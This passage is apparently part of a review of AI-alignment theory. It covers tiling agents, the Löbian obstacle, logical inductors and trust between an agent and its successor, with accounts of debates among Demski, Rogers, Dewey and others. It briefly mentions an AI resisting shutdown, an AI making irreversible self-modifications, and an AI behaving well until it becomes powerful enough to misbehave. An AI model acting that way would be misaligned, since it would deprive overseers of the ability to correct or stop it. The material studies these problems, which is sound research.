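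Trying to repeat Löb's trick with a logical inductor shows the difference. The trick would use the sentence "if the inductor's probability for this sentence today is at least 90%, then 0 = 1". Because 0 = 1 is false, this amounts to "the inductor's probability for this sentence today is below 90%". The inductor gives the sentence a probability close to 90%, while its probability for 0 = 1 goes to zero.

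Diagonal arguments still limit systems that are required never to be wrong. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) shows that no AI system can have all three properties in the title, using a program that calls the system. Extending the system to handle that program doesn't help, because one can write a new program about the extended system. The paper notes that this is a worst-case result and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A logical inductor avoids this kind of contradiction by allowing some chance of error.

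### How much the theorem gives

The guarantee concerns the long run and gives no date by which the errors become small. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days. It could therefore give absurd answers for the first trillion days and still meet the definition. A particular algorithm may do better, but no computable function can give, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the inductor's probability for that theorem stays within that margin of 1. A program could use such a function to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible.

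This is a serious weakness if one accepts Fallenstein's demand for a risk below one in 100 billion at each rewrite. The self-trust theorem gives no figure for the risk of a rewrite on a particular day. Also, if the reasoner becomes ever surer that it won't change its mind, both sides of the inequality go to zero, so the inequality holds whatever the conditional probability is. Rare changes of mind are among the cases that a designer worried about corrupted goals would most want to cover.

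Nobody could run the known algorithm on a useful scale either. Each day it tries one set of prices after another until it finds one that works. For each set, it checks every combination of true and false for the sentences the combined trader buys or sells, and each added sentence doubles the number of combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and describe their running time as "abysmal". They hoped the theory would inspire practical methods, as idealized theories of prediction had in machine learning, and suggested testing a version with simpler traders in a limited domain.

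Self-trust can also fail when the reasoner considers the beliefs it will approach in the limit instead of its beliefs on a particular later day. Garrabrant (2016) gives an example based on Peano arithmetic in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*. He adds a rule that permanently sets all of the algorithm's probabilities to zero if the theorem-prover ever finds a contradiction. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so this never happens, and the probability of an obvious truth such as "0 = 0" approaches 1.

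But the inductor's probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent can't converge to 100%. Suppose it converges to 80%. The inductor then assigns a 20% probability to the rule eventually applying, which would drop its probability for "0 = 0" to zero. Its expected limiting probability for "0 = 0" is therefore 80%, although its current probability is already almost 100%. This problem doesn't arise for any day that the inductor can compute in advance, because its probability that no contradiction will turn up by then gets close to 100%.

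Garrabrant asked whether some other logical inductor could trust its limiting beliefs. A commenter proposed one, then found a mistake in the proof. Failing to trust limiting beliefs matters little for an AI that has to trust its judgment a year from now, but it matters more for the original aim of approving an endless series of successors all at once.

The theorem's most important restriction is that it covers only a reasoner's own later beliefs. A successor that ran the same inductor on a faster chip would go through the same sequence of beliefs sooner, so the theorem would apply to its beliefs. It would not apply to a successor with a different design, and most of the value of self-improvement comes from changing the design.

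But a logical inductor can learn to trust another source. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. If a fast program produces a series of statements that are all provable, the inductor eventually gives each new one a high probability, long before the theorem-prover reaches it. This is close to the track record that Christiano had in mind, and it has the same weakness, since the inductor needs many earlier claims to check and may make mistakes while it learns. An agent cannot learn from its mistake if the mistake is building a successor that it cannot later correct.

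Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, proposes logical induction as a way for one program to estimate whether another will cooperate before the first can prove the answer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a different predictor, for worlds that contain other agents using the same predictor, and proves that a consistent version exists. The construction depends on an oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about the predictor's own predictions, so no one could run it as a program.

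Even if an agent can accurately predict what a successor will do, it still has to decide whether to build it. That requires comparing building it with the alternatives, including some that the agent may already be sure it won't choose. Garrabrant and colleagues give no guarantee that a logical inductor gives sensible answers about what would follow from something it has ruled out. A decision theory based on logical induction therefore needs a separate way to evaluate those alternatives.

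## Trusting a successor's decisions without proof

The toy agent trusts a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor concludes is true. Some researchers have since proposed weaker conditions. Morgan Rogers would let an agent rely on proofs without first proving that they are reliable. Abram Demski, who worked on tiling at MIRI, counts an agent as trusting its successor if the agent doesn't want to change the successor.

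### Relying on unproved beliefs

Rogers's post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* (2021) starts from a double standard in the toy agent. The agent relies on its own proofs every time it acts, even though it can't prove them reliable, but it won't rely on a successor's proofs until it has proved those reliable.

Rogers thinks every reasoner has to assume that its formal logic fits the world, and that this assumption must be held outside the logic. A logic consists of symbols and rules, and nothing in it guarantees that the symbols match the world. A chess program that doesn't know about castling can follow its rules perfectly and still reach false conclusions about real games. An agent therefore has to revise the assumption if experience goes against it. Once an agent makes the assumption, Rogers argues, it should accept a valid proof from anyone who uses the same logic, including a successor.

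Demski replied in the comments that this only moves the problem, because an agent that acts on both its logic L and the belief that L is sound is using a system stronger than L. As in the tower of theories, the agent can trust a successor that acts on L alone, but not one that uses the same stronger system.

Rogers answered that both agents could accept only proofs in L and use the extra belief only when applying a finished proof to the world. Demski thought this would either leave the successor with weaker reasoning than its maker or stop the maker from deciding to build it, because that decision also depends on the extra belief. He kept asking exactly how the agent would use the belief, and Rogers only sketched an answer.

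One obvious design lets an agent hand its task to any other agent with the same rule. This design fails because it can lead to the procrastination paradox. If the task is to press a button, each agent can leave it to the next, so that no agent ever presses it.

The two also disagreed about the word "trust". Rogers thought a definition must be faulty if it implies that a reasoner doesn't trust itself. Demski took trust to mean a willingness to rely on another agent for critical tasks, and blamed the toy agent for lacking it. He later wrote that he had been stubborn to insist on a definition that makes the obstacle unavoidable.

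Rogers is right that people use logic without proving it sound, and designers could build the same reliance into an AI. But that AI would no longer act only on proofs, so its designers would need some other argument that its new rule is safe.

### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. The definition is relative to a particular set of possible modifications. The first agent doesn't have to prove anything about the second, only to expect no gain from modifying it.

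The definition also covers trust between people and AI. People trust an AI in this sense if they have no reason to wish it worked differently. An AI trusts people if it doesn't want to interfere with their decisions, including a decision to shut it down.

The agents in the paper use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under this theory, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. It rates actions using its original probabilities, without updating them on what it has since observed.

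Updateless decision-making removes one common reason for self-modification. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses, because at that point paying would only lose it $10. If it thinks about this before the toss, it will want to rewrite itself so that it pays. An updateless agent would already pay, so it has no reason to rewrite itself in this case.

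The first of the paper's three main theorems is about a version of the theory in which the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it decides. Under this assumption, for any plan that includes self-modification, there is an equally valuable plan that produces the same outward behaviour without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

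Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation and never has to trust a later one. It therefore falls short of the Vingean principle.

Their second theorem covers an older and simpler version, in which the agent chooses each action separately and is uncertain about its other choices. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, tells it whether this is the first or second request, and erases its memory of the first press. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent thinks it more than two-thirds likely that its other press is red, it presses red, even though it would do better to commit to green for both presses.

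The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if some plan is at least as good overall as the agent's actual plan, each action in that plan also looks at least as good by itself. Under this assumption, and in a fair world, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But the agent then trusts itself only because of what Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

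### The third theorem

The third theorem has the same conclusion about the simpler version, but here the agent reasons about how it will make its later choice. The theorem requires five assumptions.

- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modifying action forces exactly one choice, in a different situation, and the forced choice is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fairness.** A self-modifying action is worth the same as an outwardly identical action that changes nothing, if the agent would make the forced choice anyway.
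- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** "Argmax" means the option with the highest value. The agent looks for the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later. It expects to do at least as well by leaving the later action to its own calculation of the best pair as by fixing that action now.
- **Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
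- **Knowledge of its decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will choose whichever action has the highest expected utility, though it may not know which action that is.

Let V(a) be the utility the agent expects if it does a now, and V(a, c) the utility it expects if it does a now and c later. Let m be an action that modifies the agent so that it later does b, and let m* be an action that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. In lines 2 to 6, "highest" means the highest value over all present actions a that don't modify the agent.

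1. V(m) = V(m*, b), by fairness.
2. This is at most the highest V(a, b), since m* is one of the actions that a can be.
3. This is at most the highest V(a, c) for any later action c, since b is one of the actions that c can be.
4. This is at most the highest V(a, "whichever later action belongs to the best pair"), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. This equals the highest V(a, "whichever later action looks best by itself"), by coordination.
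6. This equals the highest V(a), because the agent already knows that it will choose in this way.

So V(m) is at most the highest V(a), and the agent has no reason to prefer the self-modification. In line 3 the agent compares particular later actions, but from line 4 on it has only a description of the later action, as the Vingean principle requires.

The step from line 3 to line 4 can fail. Suppose the agent will later choose between A, which it now expects to be worth 5, and B, which it expects to be worth 9. It thinks there is a 75% chance that it will calculate correctly and pick B, and a 25% chance that it will miscalculate and pick A, so it expects its later choice to be worth 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 = 8. If it can bind itself to B now, it expects 9. Tiling fails because the agent prefers to bind itself.

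Now suppose the agent thinks it would later choose A because it had learned something new. It still expects to pick A a quarter of the time, but thinks A will be worth 13 in those cases. Its later choice is then worth 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 13 = 10, so it leaves itself free to choose later. The agent expects its later self to disagree with it equally often in both cases, so its decision depends on whether it expects the disagreement to come from an error or from better information.

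### Whether the theorem explains self-trust

The agent's reasoning depends mostly on faith in Joint Argmax. This plays much the same part as line 2 of the toy agent's reasoning, the claim that whatever the theory proves is true. This agent has to trust a choice it has not made, much as the toy agent had to trust conclusions it had not seen.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent must either value its later choice as accurately as if it knew what that choice would be, or overvalue it, though it doesn't have to know the choice itself. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is.

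The theorem explains how confidence in a general way of choosing removes an agent's wish to force particular choices, but not why the agent should have that confidence. An agent that badly overrates its future judgment also satisfies the assumption, and will fail to constrain its future choices when it should. For safety, one would also want to know that the trust is deserved.

The new assumption still has an advantage over the old one, since Löb's theorem doesn't stop a probabilistic agent from expecting its later choices to be good. But in the proof, the agent forms expectations about its own expectations, which can cause contradictions. Demski and colleagues suggest using the 2013 reflection principle to avoid them. They call their theorems mathematical sketches and don't give an algorithm that satisfies all five assumptions.

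A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by some amount ε. The error enters the chain once, at line 4, and later steps don't enlarge it, so the agent's preference for modifying itself never exceeds ε. In the example above, ε is 1, which is exactly what the agent gains by binding itself to B.

The follow-up then considers an agent that repeatedly makes the same kind of choice and learns from the results. Under further conditions, the average size of the error shrinks to zero. One version of the result requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions, though less and less often. Large errors can still occur occasionally while the average shrinks to zero, as long as they become rare enough. This is a serious limitation if the agent can make an irreversible change during one of those errors.

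Demski and colleagues expect realistic theorems to keep some limits on self-modification for a related reason. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any time it has seen only part of the consequences.

Logical induction gives a reasoner approximate trust in its later beliefs, which might supply the missing confidence, but it is hard to combine with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent acts on its earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything because it has done almost no computation at that point. Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts as if it had updated on its later calculations unless it has a good reason not to. They have conjectures about how to get one, but no theorem.

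### What Demski gave up and what he kept

In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) invited people to work with him on tiling. When a commenter asked how important the Löbian obstacle was, he replied that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling". He thought probabilistic results could be strong enough and would need solutions that looked less suspicious. He also thought expected utility was a better way to understand agents, and he preferred proving safety properties of a whole system to proving that each action is safe.

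Demski kept a role for similar reasoning in cooperation, where Löb's theorem can help. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they find a proof that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, then each program finds a proof that the other will, and so cooperates. The theory can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that both cooperate. Demski hoped to replace Löb's theorem here with Payor's lemma, a related result whose proof doesn't need a self-referential sentence, because he thought it might make such cooperation more robust.

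The commenter also suggested studying AI whose learning algorithm stays fixed while the system it produces becomes very capable, as in current deep learning. The commenter thought it might be easier to establish good properties for such systems than for AI that can rewrite everything about itself. Demski was less hopeful. He argued that if nobody understands the algorithm that training produces, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement.

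His objection makes trust in successors relevant to systems that nobody designed to rewrite themselves. But it doesn't bring back the Löbian obstacle, since an agent that emerges from training need not act on proofs. *The Löbian Obstacle, And Why You Should Care*, a post written a decade after the 2013 draft, still argues that the original problem is important for alignment.

Demski called tiling perhaps the best-motivated approach to theoretical AI safety, but knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing it. He attributed this partly to how soon people expect advanced AI, since tiling results were far from giving practical advice that wasn't already obvious. He could also imagine researchers completely solving how an AI can trust its successor, at least for an AI with precisely specified values, without learning much about when people can trust an AI.

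Four people joined Demski's project in spring 2025, and two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, co-authored *Understanding Trust*. Demski followed it later that year with *Communication & Trust*. The first paper treats self-modifications as a special class of actions that always work as intended. In the second, the agent thinks there is some probability that any action might disrupt its own computation. This is more realistic, since an ordinary action can damage a computer by accident. In January 2026 Demski described the change as an incremental improvement. He had funding to continue through the year and hoped that new work on how agents form concepts would help define agency and alignment precisely.

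Demski's standard of evidence is also very different from the one Fallenstein set in 2013. On the page *Abram Demski*, which describes his research to applicants for the AI safety training programme MATS, he writes that it is impossible to prove absolute safety without assumptions. He asks researchers to keep track of the assumptions they need and connect them rigorously into an argument.

### Dewey's assessment and the replies

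Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, followed its 2016 reviews with a broader assessment of MIRI's research. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) covers the attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. One topic he listed was how an agent can reason about similar agents with more computing power without simulating them.

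Dewey estimated a 20% chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build aligned AI, if researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered the figure to about 10% after allowing for other work. He knew of no case where anyone had used a complete description of this kind to find or fix a problem in a real AI system. Few AI researchers outside MIRI supported the approach. He thought training AI to reason in ways people demonstrate or approve of was more promising.

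These figures are for the whole programme, so they don't give the odds for tiling alone. The lack of applications still counts against tiling, since even the 2025 theorems don't describe an agent that anyone could build. The lack of outside support is weaker evidence, because Dewey thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up.

Soares replied that he didn't expect advanced AI to need code that was "literally bug-free or literally proven-safe". He compared the mistakes that worried him to an early decision about how the C programming language stores text, which still causes security flaws decades later. He wrote that MIRI wanted basic theory to avoid such mistakes, much as probability theory helps people design learning systems. This defence holds even if the Löbian obstacle never appears in a real system, as long as designers can learn something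 useful from the theory about the systems they build.

Wei Dai questioned the comparison with training AI on human reasoning, an approach whose leading version was Christiano's. Dai suspected that the approach looked better mainly because fewer people had looked for its flaws. Christiano answered that his proposal was concrete enough to criticize easily, and that many of its difficulties would eventually arise for MIRI too. He thought this was a reason to work on the shared difficulties before problems such as self-reference.

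A commenter on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a LessWrong discussion of Dewey's post, quoted Victoria Krakovna's argument that MIRI's research was useful because it explored assumptions no other group was exploring. Dewey partly agreed. He thought others were unlikely to do the work if MIRI stopped, and even a 10% chance of success made him keen to support some of it. Five years later, Rice and Manheim (2022) still described the approach as one of the most controversial in the field in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*.

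Dewey also expected that if a lack of basic theory were dangerous, some of the resulting failures would probably show up in earlier AI systems, while researchers could still respond. He made an exception for failures that appear only once a system is very capable, such as when an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Early failures would give no warning of these, so people would have to decide whether to trust the system before seeing it fail.
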